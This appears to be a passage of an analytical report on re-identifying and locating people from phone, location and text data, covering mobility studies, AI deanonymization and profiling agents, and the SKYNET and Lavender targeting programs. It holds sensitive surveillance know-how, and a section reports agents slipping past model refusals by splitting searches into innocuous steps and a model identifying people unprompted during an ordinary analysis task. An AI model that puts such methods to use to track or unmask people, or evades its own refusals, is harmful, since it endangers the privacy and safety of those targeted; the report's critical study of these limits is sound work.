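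They used four datasets. Three came from services where people check in at venues: BrightKite, Gowalla and Weeplaces. The fourth consisted of call records from Rio de Janeiro. Each person's history becomes a list of places in the order they visited them, and the researchers estimated how uncertain the next place remains once someone knows the list so far. This quantity is called entropy, and its unit is the bit. An entropy of three bits leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely places, and each further bit doubles the number. They estimated it as

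*S* = *N* log₂ *N* / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N),

where *N* is the number of visits and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of places, starting at visit *i*, that hasn't appeared earlier in the list. Someone who repeats the same long sequences week after week has large values of Λ and so a low entropy.

To measure what an associate's records reveal about a target, the researchers calculated the cross-entropy by looking for the target's sequences of places in the associate's earlier history instead of the target's own. If the director often goes from her office to one restaurant and then to a club, and her assistant made the same trip in earlier weeks, the assistant's history reduces the uncertainty about the director's next stop.

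Finally, they converted each entropy into a predictability: the highest share of next places that any algorithm could guess correctly from that information. The main finding is that the histories of just ten associates gave between 80% and 100% of the predictability of the person's own history. The Weeplaces data shows how this builds up:

| Information used | Highest possible share of correct guesses |
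|---|---|
| The person's own history | 47.1% (average) |
| The top-ranked associate | 17.4% (median) |
| The top-ranked stranger | 12.4% (median) |
| The three top-ranked strangers | 19.6% (median) |
| Associates, extrapolated beyond ten | 44.3% |
| Strangers, extrapolated beyond ten | 39.8% |

Chen and colleagues report that strangers' records can supply up to 85% of a person's predictability. A stranger here is someone who repeatedly checked in at the same places as the person at about the same time but had no recorded tie to them. The person's predictability is 47%, so strangers' records supply at most about 40%, and even a perfect algorithm using only those records would be wrong about three times in five. A single associate contributes much less than the figure for ten might suggest.

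Other people's records seem to be informative because those people visit the same places as the target, whether or not they go at the same time. In the two datasets that allowed a test, people who visited the same places several hours before or after the target were almost as informative as people who were there at the same time. In the check-in data, ten associates had collectively visited between 30% and 40% of a person's distinct places, and ten strangers had visited between 15% and 30%. In Rio the shares were 80% for associates and 65% for strangers, but a "place" there is the whole area covered by an antenna, so two people can visit the same place without ever being on the same street.

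To be included in the comparison of ten associates with ten strangers, a person needed at least ten of each and at least 150 recorded visits. Only 33 BrightKite users, 97 Gowalla users, 199 Weeplaces users and 484 phone customers in Rio qualified. People with this many recorded visits, whose associates are also in the data, are unlikely to resemble someone who is hiding, which limits what these results show about a real search.

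The researchers also used the target's own records to rank associates and strangers by how often they had been in the same place as the target. A searcher with no location records for the director could still list her known friends and family, but couldn't tell which ten were most informative, and couldn't find the right strangers at all. University of Rochester's *A ‘cautionary tale’ about location tracking*, a press article on the study, includes the warning that "switching off your location data is not going to entirely help". The warning is fair for someone whose friends keep sharing their locations, but the finding about strangers, which depends on data the person would have switched off, is weaker evidence for it.

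### How far real predictions fall short

Predictability is an upper limit on accuracy, and actual predictions can fall well below it. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) compared the two using the locations of 454 students in the Copenhagen study, recorded every 15 minutes for three months to a year. The limit for predicting a student's next place was typically about 68%. A simple model that used only the current place was right about 40% of the time, and the best model in the paper was right less than 45% of the time.

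The main obstacle was that people keep going to new places. Between 20% and 25% of the students' moves were to somewhere they had not been before during the study, and they visited about 70% of their places only once. A model that chooses only from places a person has already visited will always get moves to new places wrong. If real predictors fell short of the Weeplaces limits by the same proportion, even data from many associates would produce a correct guess less than a third of the time.

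Cuttone and colleagues also gave their model information about calls, texts and nearby Bluetooth devices, but this barely improved its predictions. The result doesn't show that other people's records are useless, because the Bluetooth data covered only the number and variety of nearby devices, not whose they were or where those people had been before. The model therefore couldn't have used a friend's favorite bar to predict where a student would go next.

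Accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. When the task changed from predicting the students' next place to predicting which 50-meter square they would be in 15 minutes later, the limit rose to about 95% and the simple model's accuracy to about 70%. Almost all of that accuracy came from guessing that people would stay where they were. That guess may be enough for someone planning to find the director at home at three in the morning, but it is little help in predicting a trip she has never made.

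### Estimating where someone lives

Where a person lives changes less often than where they go next. People tend to have friends who live nearby, and by 2010 researchers had shown that they could predict Facebook users' locations from those of their friends. Gallagher, Seshagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Your Friends Reveal Where You Are*, tested this kind of prediction when only a few locations in the network are known, so that many people have no friend with a known location.

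One study built a network of 688 ZIP codes in Virginia, linking each to the ten ZIP codes where its residents had the strongest Facebook ties. It then hid most of the locations and tried four kinds of algorithm to recover them. The best one was very simple. It places each unknown point at the average position of its neighbors, repeats this until every point has a position, and then matches each position to an available real location.

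When 10% of the locations were known, the average error was 16 km, against 188 km for random guesses. When half were known, it was 2.4 km. But the error of the random guesses falls almost exactly in proportion to the share of known locations, which suggests that the averages count known locations as having no error. If so, the average error for the unknown locations alone would be about 18 km with 10% known and 4.7 km with half known.

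The points in this experiment are ZIP codes, not people. A tie between two ZIP codes averages over thousands of friendships, while a single person's friends are far more scattered. The algorithm also had a list in which every location belonged to exactly one point, so each known location ruled out a wrong answer for the remaining points. These results are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't show how accurately someone could find the director's house from her friends' addresses.

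### Finding associates from movement data

All of these methods require knowing who a person's associates are. With app location data, a searcher has to infer that from where people go. *walk2friends* (Backes, Pang and colleagues, 2017) noted that the US National Security Agency was already known to collect location data to find unknown associates of its targets.

Earlier methods for inferring friendships mostly looked for places that two people had in common. Backes and colleagues found that more than half of the pairs in their Instagram data shared no places, so these methods could not assess those pairs. Their own method compares people's overall habits instead.

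The method first builds a network that links people to the places they visit, with stronger links to places they visit often. From each person it then takes many random walks that alternate between people and places, going from the person to one of their places, then to someone else who goes there, then to one of that person's places. These chains go into skip-gram, a small neural network originally developed to learn the meanings of words from the words around them. Skip-gram gives each person a list of numbers, and people with similar surroundings in the chains get similar lists. Finally, the method scores each pair of people by how similar their lists are, without needing any examples of known friendships.

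The method reached an AUC of 0.8 on millions of Instagram check-ins, meaning it scored a random pair of friends above a random pair of strangers 80% of the time. This was 13% to 20% better than earlier methods. The method still worked for people with as few as five check-ins and could identify some friends who had no place in common.

A program with an AUC of 0.8 still produces many false leads. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, one woman has 50 friends. The program might find a third of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It would list about 17 of her friends and about 500 other people, a precision of around 3%. An analyst could use that list to choose whom to look into further, but it would be far too inaccurate to treat as a list of her associates. The method also needs some record of a person's own movements, so it can't find the associates of someone who has left none.

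More recent models are more accurate. *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on histories of visits, then trains it further on known friendships in Foursquare and Gowalla data from three cities. One part of the model takes into account who else was at the same place at about the same time. In Tokyo, a true friend appeared among the model's ten highest-ranked candidates 78% of the time, compared with 71% for the strongest competing model and 32% for EBM, an older method based on how often and where two people's visits coincide.

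When Hsu and colleagues skipped general training on movement data and trained the model directly on known friendships, it did slightly better at finding friends. General training therefore explains less of the gains than the paper's overall results might suggest. The test was also probably easier than searching a real town, where nearly all pairs of people are strangers. Another general movement model, UniTraj, had an average precision of about 0.5 in Tokyo and Austin, roughly what guessing would achieve if half of the test pairs were real friends.

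Two people can be friends on an app without spending time together. Researchers who study physical encounters also have to decide which ones suggest a relationship. *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties* (2026) built encounter networks from phone locations supplied by the data company Cuebiq. It excluded every place in a person's home or work neighborhood, since people who live or work close together will overlap there whether or not they know each other. This removes many false ties, but also real ones between neighbors and colleagues. The same rule would remove most of Tomas's meetings with the director at her office from the searcher's data.

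### What machine learning adds

Much of what can be learned from other people's records requires no machine learning. An attacker's chance of reaching someone through a contact depends on the person's number of contacts and the share of phones the attacker controls, and the two-hop figures come from counting links. In the Virginia experiment, the best method was an average. Someone with access to a phone company's records could do all of this with ordinary software.

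Machine learning helps most with deciding which people are worth following. In Tokyo, TraXion reached 78%, compared with 32% for EBM. walk2friends can suggest ties between people who have never been in the same place, which counting shared visits can't do.

Language models may also make it cheaper to identify a person's associates. Thees and colleagues point out that naming people from location data at scale used to require skills in programming, data cleaning and searching public sources. At the average cost in their experiment, a searcher could try to name a person's 50 contacts for about $112. If the agents did as well as in Switzerland, they would name about 21 of them. They would probably do worse on real records, and they would need location data for each contact.

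None of these methods can find a person's current location unless someone's device has recorded it. If the director's driver, guards and family all leave their phones behind, a model can still estimate her likely location from their earlier routines, with the limits that Cuttone and colleagues found. To know where she actually is, a searcher would need another source, such as a street camera that records the car.

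## Experiments with AI models that identify and profile people

Thees and colleagues' cost of $2.24 per person comes from one experiment with 43 volunteers. Other researchers have run larger tests, but nearly all give the model text, such as forum posts or interviews, instead of phone or location records. These tests are still useful because the model's task is similar. It has to pick out revealing details, search for people who fit them, and decide whether the best candidate is the right one.

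### Naming people from their posts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarized each person's posts, removing names, usernames, web addresses and anything else that directly identified the person, but keeping employers, cities, hobbies and colleagues' names. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

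The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did worse with people who wrote less about themselves. Of 36 people who had asked for feedback on their résumés in a software careers forum, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. Lermen and colleagues think this is because many of them discussed software in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

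The researchers also tested the agent on people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had released interviews in which 125 scientists described how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. The researchers chose the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the agent named nine of them correctly and two wrongly. The researchers judged these matches themselves, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers.

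The agent found nine matches among 33 cases, but those were the most promising cases. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic released, most of them with people in other kinds of work, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up through several rounds of checking. It used a small model, so a stronger one might have found more.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

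When an agent searches the open web, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for matches only within a fixed set of profiles. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. It works in four stages:

- **Extract.** A language model reads each person's posts and writes a short biography from them.
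- **Search.** Another model turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system keeps the 100 Hacker News users whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn profile.
- **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or rejects them all. A more expensive one, GPT-5.2, then compares that candidate with the LinkedIn profile.
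- **Calibrate.** GPT-5.2 also gives a confidence score, and the system answers only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer answers, but more of them are right.

For comparison, they adapted a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used in 2008 to identify people in anonymized film ratings released by Netflix. The adapted version reduces each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and scores a pair of people by

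similarity = total weight of the attributes they share / total weight of the attributes that either has.

An attribute that *c* people have gets the weight 1/log(1 + *c*), so rare attributes count for more. An employer with 10 people in the data counts almost four times as much as a city with 10,000. The table shows the share of the 987 people that each method found:

| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
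|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2008 method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The increase from 0.1% to 45.1% is partly due to a weak baseline. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for ratings, and reducing what people write about themselves to a checklist discards most of it. In another test, both methods had the same information, the films that Reddit users had discussed. At 99% precision, the older method found nobody and the new one found 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, the new one found 48% of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in two parts of the site, but 3% of those with one film in common.

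The system's success rate fell fairly slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it identified 68% of people among 1,000 Hacker News users and about 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extend this trend to estimate 45% among a million users, a number they did not test.

In all of these tests, the right person was among the candidates. To estimate what happens when most people have no match, the researchers split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, and added about 5,000 other users whose later part was missing. They report that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a version of the system would find 9% of the people who had a match, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct.

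A test on 5,000 unmatched users is weak support for the 90% precision estimate. True matches are so rare that a single wrong answer among those users would lower the estimate to about 4%, so the 90% figure must be based on zero errors. But zero errors in 5,000 searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, which would make the precision about 1.5%.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to their own LinkedIn page is probably not trying to hide. The researchers argue that the system would find fewer people in practice but would not be expected to make wrong guesses more often. Even if they are right, a smaller share of its guesses would be correct. If the agent in the first test had correctly identified only a tenth as many people and still named 25 wrong ones, fewer than half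 of its names would have been correct.

Wen and Li's main experiment has a similar limitation. Everyone in it had a public web page, so its results do not apply to the population as a whole. The researchers generated 822 fictional interviews around real people who had discussed their work under their own names on Reddit, and blocked Reddit from the search results. The best five of the 15 model setups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

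### Building a profile from a name

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how much an AI agent could find out about a person, starting with their name and employer. The subjects were 30 consenting researchers who were each first author on a paper at a computer science conference. The agent wrote search queries, discarded results that looked irrelevant or repetitive, read the remaining pages and photos, and added, corrected or deleted facts in a profile. It repeated this for up to five rounds, using gaps in the profile to choose its next searches. Three computer science PhD students did the same task by hand.

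| Who did the search | Facts per person | Share correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 |

The paper's figure of under $3 per person is for Gemini, which took slightly longer than the students but found six times as many facts. About seven facts in each Gemini profile were wrong, while the students made no errors. The students were not professional investigators, who might have found more.

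Accuracy varied with the type of fact and with the model. These are some of the 17 categories, with results for the four models the researchers tried in their agent:

| Type of fact | Average accuracy | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, awards and projects | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Relatives, friends and professional contacts | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Current location and addresses | 87% | 80% | 95% |
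| Phone numbers, emails and accounts | 86% | 73% | 100% |
| Career history | 74% | 50% | 97% |
| Personality, values and beliefs | 52% | 21% | 100% |

The second row matters most for finding someone through their associates, because an agent could get some of their names from public pages.

Academics publish an unusual amount about themselves, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent took six minutes per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts in their profiles. One volunteer had posted publicly about cafes and restaurants with location tags. The agent used the dates and places to infer the volunteer's pattern of life, including a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of income.

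### Working out where a photo was taken

The buildings, plants or road signs in a photo can reveal where someone was. Researchers usually test how well models identify these places using standard sets of photos with known locations. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that in most of these sets, between 56% and 98% of the photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data (the images that models train on or look up). A model could therefore do well by recognizing the photographer and guessing a place where that person had taken pictures before.

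Removing the overlap from two of the tests changed the rankings. PLONK and GeoRanker, the specialized systems that had been ahead, fell to fourth and third. Two general models that can read images but have no special training for the task moved up to first and second. This suggests that a searcher may not need specialized software. But a ranking doesn't show how close the guesses are, and the best model could still put many photos in the wrong town.

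The choice of photos also matters, because famous landmarks are easy to recognize. *Not Where You Think* (2026) filters out landmark-like photos and uses 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, which are closer to what people post from their own street.

Of 49 images that Chen and colleagues' agent collected, seven still had hidden metadata, which included the camera model and in some cases where the photo was taken.

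### Tests on records instead of text

Few experiments have given language models personal metadata. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the Netflix ratings and makes the closest comparison with an older method. The researchers copied between two and eight ratings from each of 1,000 users, then changed some ratings by a star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. An agent was given one of these fragments and had to find the user it came from. It had plain-language instructions and could write and run its own code.

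With only two ratings, an agent based on GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time. The paper mainly compares this with 56% for the 2008 method, but that figure comes from a version that tolerated date differences of only 14 days. With a tolerance of 21 days, which matches how the researchers had altered the dates, the 2008 method reached 60%. With eight ratings, both methods found the right user about 99% of the time. An agent based on Claude 4.5 found the right user 53% of the time with two ratings, which is worse than the 2008 method.

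A film rating resembles a location record because both link a person identified by a code to an item or place at a certain time. The Netflix test therefore suggests that an agent could match location records without an expert writing the software, and that the gain in accuracy would be largest when the searcher has very few data points. But the test's pool had only 1,000 people and always included the right one.

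Thees and colleagues' Swiss experiment is the most direct test on location data. The agents found homes and workplaces much as older programs do, by dividing the map into small squares and counting points. In two cases, they found the right person but didn't name them because they judged the evidence too weak. In two others, they found the right household, which gave them at least the surname. They did best with people in a public residential register, and relied on a Swiss government register to see how many homes were in each building. They would probably do worse in a country without such registers.

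Other recent work has models infer things from movement or phone data:

- *HiCoTraj* (2025) turns location points into a written account of each week, from which a language model infers demographic traits.
- *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) uses phone locations from Shenzhen linked to each person's age, occupation, income, home and workplace. Its researchers kept 666,390 of about 4.2 million devices and left out taxi drivers and food couriers, so its results may not apply to someone like Tomas, who drives for a living.
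- *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) presents an app that passes a phone's photos, calendar, contacts and locations to a language model.
- *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) simulates the city of Allentown, Pennsylvania, including call detail records and the cells each phone used during a call, to test how well models investigate crimes. The researchers know every right answer, but simulated people may have more regular habits than real ones.

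Most of the evidence on AI re-identification is therefore about text, and it would carry over to metadata only if several conditions held. First, a public source would have to link a place or number to a name. A forum post often contains search terms, such as an employer or a project, but a call record has only numbers, times and perhaps a cell tower. Second, the locations would have to be precise enough to point to one building, which tower records are not, and frequent enough to show a routine. Most phones in the Utah app data would fail that requirement. Third, the model would have to recognize when the target isn't in the data.

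People can choose what they write, but someone who never mentions an employer online still goes to work, and their phone may record the trip.

### When models refuse

Commercial models sometimes refuse to help with this kind of search. When Chen and colleagues asked models without web access about people, refusal rates ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V3 to 97% for Qwen3 Coder. With web search on, none of the five services they tried refused. Google's Gemini research agent refused every request, but the Gemini model inside the researchers' own agent refused only 3%, probably because their agent splits the work into ordinary-looking steps, such as summarizing a page or judging whether a search result is relevant.

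Telling models not to identify people has had mixed results. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on 143 interviews whose interviewees at least one model had previously identified, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%. GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest reasoning setting stopped naming people altogether, while Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also named nobody, but the right name still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews, visible to anyone with access to those results. Chen and colleagues gave their agent's models a similar instruction, and it blocked almost nothing.

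Models can also identify someone when nobody has asked them to. In a test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked anonymized records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis task. A refusal rule based only on the user's request would miss these cases.

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, Lermen adds that people can't rely on refusals or provider monitoring when models can be downloaded and run by their users. Two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's test used such models. Refusals probably stop some casual users, but they would be a minor obstacle for an agency or a criminal group with a programmer.

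### What it costs to find someone

The cost of finding a person consists of the costs of getting the data, joining it with other data, inferring something from it, and checking the answer. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the first of these by calculating what US federal agents would pay to know a suspect's location around the clock for 28 days. The estimate includes agents' time at $50 an hour and running costs, but not equipment.

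| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Following covertly with five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device attached to the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Tracking by the phone company, cheapest rate | $0.04 | $30 |

GPS was about 770 times cheaper than five cars because nobody had to follow the suspect around the clock. But Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of reviewing the data and acting on it. At their rate, an analyst who spent one eight-hour day on a month of phone locations would cost $400, against as little as $30 for the data. AI can reduce that second cost, which the experiments measure only in part:

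| Study | Getting the data | Joining and inference | Checking the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankston and Soltani | $0.04 to $275 an hour | Not counted | Not counted |
| Lermen and colleagues | Free public posts | $1 to $4 per person | Only the agent's own checks |
| Chen and colleagues | Free public pages | Under $3 per person | Only the agent's own checks |
| Thees and colleagues | Simulated, so no cost | $2.24 per person | Only the agent's own checks |

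The AI studies report a single cost for joining data and making inferences from it because the agents do both together. Only Chen and colleagues timed people on the same task, and their students took 18 minutes per profile. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $15, roughly five times as much as the agent. The difference per correct fact is larger, at about three cents for the agent and a dollar for the students. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't time an investigator.

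Checking the names an AI agent finds may now cost more than the search. The agent in the Hacker News test produced 251 names for at most $1,352. If an analyst paid $50 an hour needed an hour to confirm each name, that would add $12,550. The agent's confidence scores could reduce this work, since Wen and Li found that keeping only high-confidence answers raised the precision of their six strongest setups from 18–45% to 89–97%. But a searcher who skips the human check would still act on some wrong names.

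An organization that already has the location data could save a lot of money. Paying a person to spend a day on each of 50 contacts, at $400 a day, would cost $20,000. Agents would cost about $112 at the Swiss price, and half an hour of checking for each of the 20 or so names they might produce would bring the total to around $600. At that price, the organization could afford to look into the director's driver and the driver's cousin as well as her closest colleagues, provided that the real records were as clean as the simulated ones.

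## Software that flags people as targets from phone records

Armed forces and spy agencies have also used software to judge from phone records whether someone is a courier or a militant, which is much harder to check than a name. Leaked slides describe one such program, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) SKYNET. Israeli officers have described another, Lavender, to journalists. Neither the NSA nor the Israeli military has published an audit of its program's errors.

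### Hayden's remark

In April 2014 Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, debated the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University. Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who had said that "metadata absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life". Hayden called the description correct and added, "We kill people based on metadata." Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA* includes the exchange.

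People usually quote that sentence alone. Hayden's next words were "But that's not what we do with this metadata", apparently meaning the phone records of Americans, which the NSA had been collecting since October 2001. According to ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014), Hayden said analysts could check a suspicious number against those records but did not use them to map anyone's social network or habits. He was therefore admitting the practice against targets abroad while denying it against people at home. The remark left open how much other intelligence a strike needed, and whether phone data helped choose targets or only find them.

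Two months earlier, the US news site The Intercept had reported on the second of these uses. It described how the US government used information about calls to track people it had already decided to kill. Its sources were a former drone operator and documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. A strike aimed at a phone's position will hit someone else if the target isn't the one carrying the phone.

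In a signature strike, the attackers target people whose behavior fits a pattern they associate with militants, and they may not know the targets' names. Hayden has defended these strikes, writing that the intelligence behind them "always had multiple threads and deep history". A PBS interviewer who quoted that line pointed out that the same chapter tells how the US got the wrong one-legged man. Hayden also rejected outside estimates of bystander deaths based on intelligence he had seen, which the public can't check.

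### How SKYNET looked for couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of 20 NSA slides from June 2012, describes a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The search covered about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts deliberately avoided call chaining (following contacts outward from a known number) because they wanted to find strangers who used their phones the way couriers did.

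Software first reduced each phone's records to 80 measurements of its owner's travel and pattern of life. One was the number of different cells the phone had used, because couriers traveled more than most people. A second slide deck among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists other behaviors the NSA looked for, including only receiving calls, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off. It also lists shared contacts and traveling together, so the wider program did consider people's associates.

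The analysts knew of only seven phones that belonged to couriers. Their first detector averaged the measurements of those phones and looked for others close to the average. They then tried a random forest, the method that Li and colleagues used on travel data. They trained it to distinguish the couriers' phones from random Pakistani phones, assuming that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. To test it, they left out one of the seven, trained on the rest, and checked whether the model could find the missing one, repeating this for each phone.

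Finally, they added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The results are easiest to read in a copy hosted by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties group. These are the false positive rates when the detector was set to miss half of the couriers:

| Detector | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the known couriers | 20% |
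| Random forest | 0.18% |
| Random forest with the extra examples | 0.008% |

The evidence behind the last figure is thin. With seven couriers, a measured recall of about half is compatible with a true recall anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. The 0.008% rate is eight of the 100,000 random test phones. The extra examples were chosen partly for their travel patterns, so the model learned from them what analysts already believed a courier looked like. The model did slightly worse with these examples on another measure, which rewards ranking the left-out courier near the top.

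When the analysts searched all 55 million phones, the highest-scoring one that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. The slide lists his employer and his number in TIDE, a US database of suspected terrorists, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan has "absolutely" denied belonging to either, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who travels to meet militants would leave records much like a courier's. The analysts presented him among their findings and gave no sign that they considered him a false alarm.

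### What a tiny error rate does to 55 million people

At a false positive rate of 0.18%, a search of 55 million phones wrongly flags

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 people.

At 0.008%, it wrongly flags

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 people.

Because the second rate rests on about eight phones, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2,000 to 9,000. To turn these counts into a precision, one also needs the number of real couriers, which the slides don't give. The table tries three guesses, assuming that the program finds half of them:

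| Real couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Unless al-Qaeda's leaders had thousands of couriers, most of the people flagged had nothing to do with them. Machine learning has improved a lot since 2012, but a newer model would still have to find a small number of couriers among millions of people. To find half of 1,000 couriers and be right about 90% of the people it flagged, it could wrongly flag no more than about one person in a million. To confirm that error rate, its developers would need to test it on millions of phones whose owners were known to be innocent.

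An analyst could, however, start with the highest-scoring phones instead of treating everyone above the threshold alike. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and six of the top 100, compared with 0.13. The program was clearly finding the kind of phones that interested the agency. But the people the NSA monitored were not necessarily couriers, and it was not monitoring the other 94 phones in the top 100.

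No published document shows that the United States killed anyone based on a SKYNET score alone. The courier slides don't mention strikes, and the analysts called their results "preliminary". The most likely use of a high score was to choose which phones to monitor next, and a list that is 90% wrong may still be useful for that. The scores could also have contributed to strike decisions alongside other intelligence.

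A court case might have settled some of this, but the judge dismissed it after the government argued that the evidence was a state secret. Bilal Abdul Kareem, a journalist from New York, had sued over what he believed were US attempts to kill him. The NSA didn't answer SPYSCAPE's question about whether it still uses SKYNET or something like it.

### Lavender

The Israeli program had far more data on a much smaller population. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members.

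Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The organization believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. In a 2021 book, the unit's commander had proposed a "target machine" and listed things that could raise a person's score, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant (The Intercept, 2024) and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

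The fullest account of the scoring is *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org. They say that Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that officers choose the score above which a person becomes a target. The inputs include phone locations, call metadata, payments, camera and drone footage, and family ties. Rehak credits earlier journalism for this list, so the interview doesn't independently confirm it.

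The method in the 2023 presentation is positive-unlabeled learning, which is meant for cases where some members of a group are known and a much larger number of people may or may not be members. In the textbook version, a model first learns to distinguish the known members from everyone else. Its scores are too low because some of the other people are members too, so the method divides each score by the average score of known members the model hasn't seen before. If that average is 0.2, a new person who scores 0.1 has about a 0.1/0.2 = 50% chance of being a member.

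The rescaling works only if the known members are a random sample of all members. If they are mostly commanders who change phones often, the model will give higher scores to people who change phones, as many civilians do in a war. No public source shows whether Lavender corrects its scores this way. SKYNET's designers assumed that everyone not on their list was innocent.

### The 10% error rate and the 20-second check

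The officers told Abraham that the army considered about 10% of Lavender's identifications to be errors. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, the figure came from a random sample of the program's predictions. The intelligence unit judged 90% of the sample correct, and the military then approved the program for wide use.

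The 10% error rate most likely applies to the people Lavender flagged. If the program had misjudged a tenth of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents, it would have made 220,000 mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a list of 37,000. If 10% of the list was wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on it even by the army's own standard. That implies a false positive rate of about 0.17%, almost the same as SKYNET's 0.18%. Lavender's precision would still be 90%, compared with under 5% for SKYNET, because members of armed groups were far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan.

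But the 90% is uncertain. Nobody has published the sample size, the evidence the checkers used or their definition of a member. If they checked 100 people and found ten errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. The result would also apply only to the threshold in use at the time. Lowering it to get more targets would add people the program had rated less likely to be members.

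Human review could have caught some errors. One officer said it took about 20 seconds per target, mostly to confirm that the person was male, and that staff often served as a "rubber stamp". At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, while an analyst who spent a day on each would need about a century. AI agents offer the same time saving to someone looking into 50 contacts, but they do the research, whereas these officers skipped most of it.

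The speed matters because the army had run short of targets. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in the +972 opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that two days into the war, the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved. By day 35, the army said it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

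Ben Daniel argues that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The numbers are consistent with that argument but don't prove it. The 15,000 targets included buildings, which another program, The Gospel, helped suggest, and nobody has published how many targets came from either system. In the same account, Netanyahu says "I don't care about targets" and demands that the army bring down buildings anyway, which suggests that a shortage of named targets might not have held the army back for long.

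### The Israeli military's account

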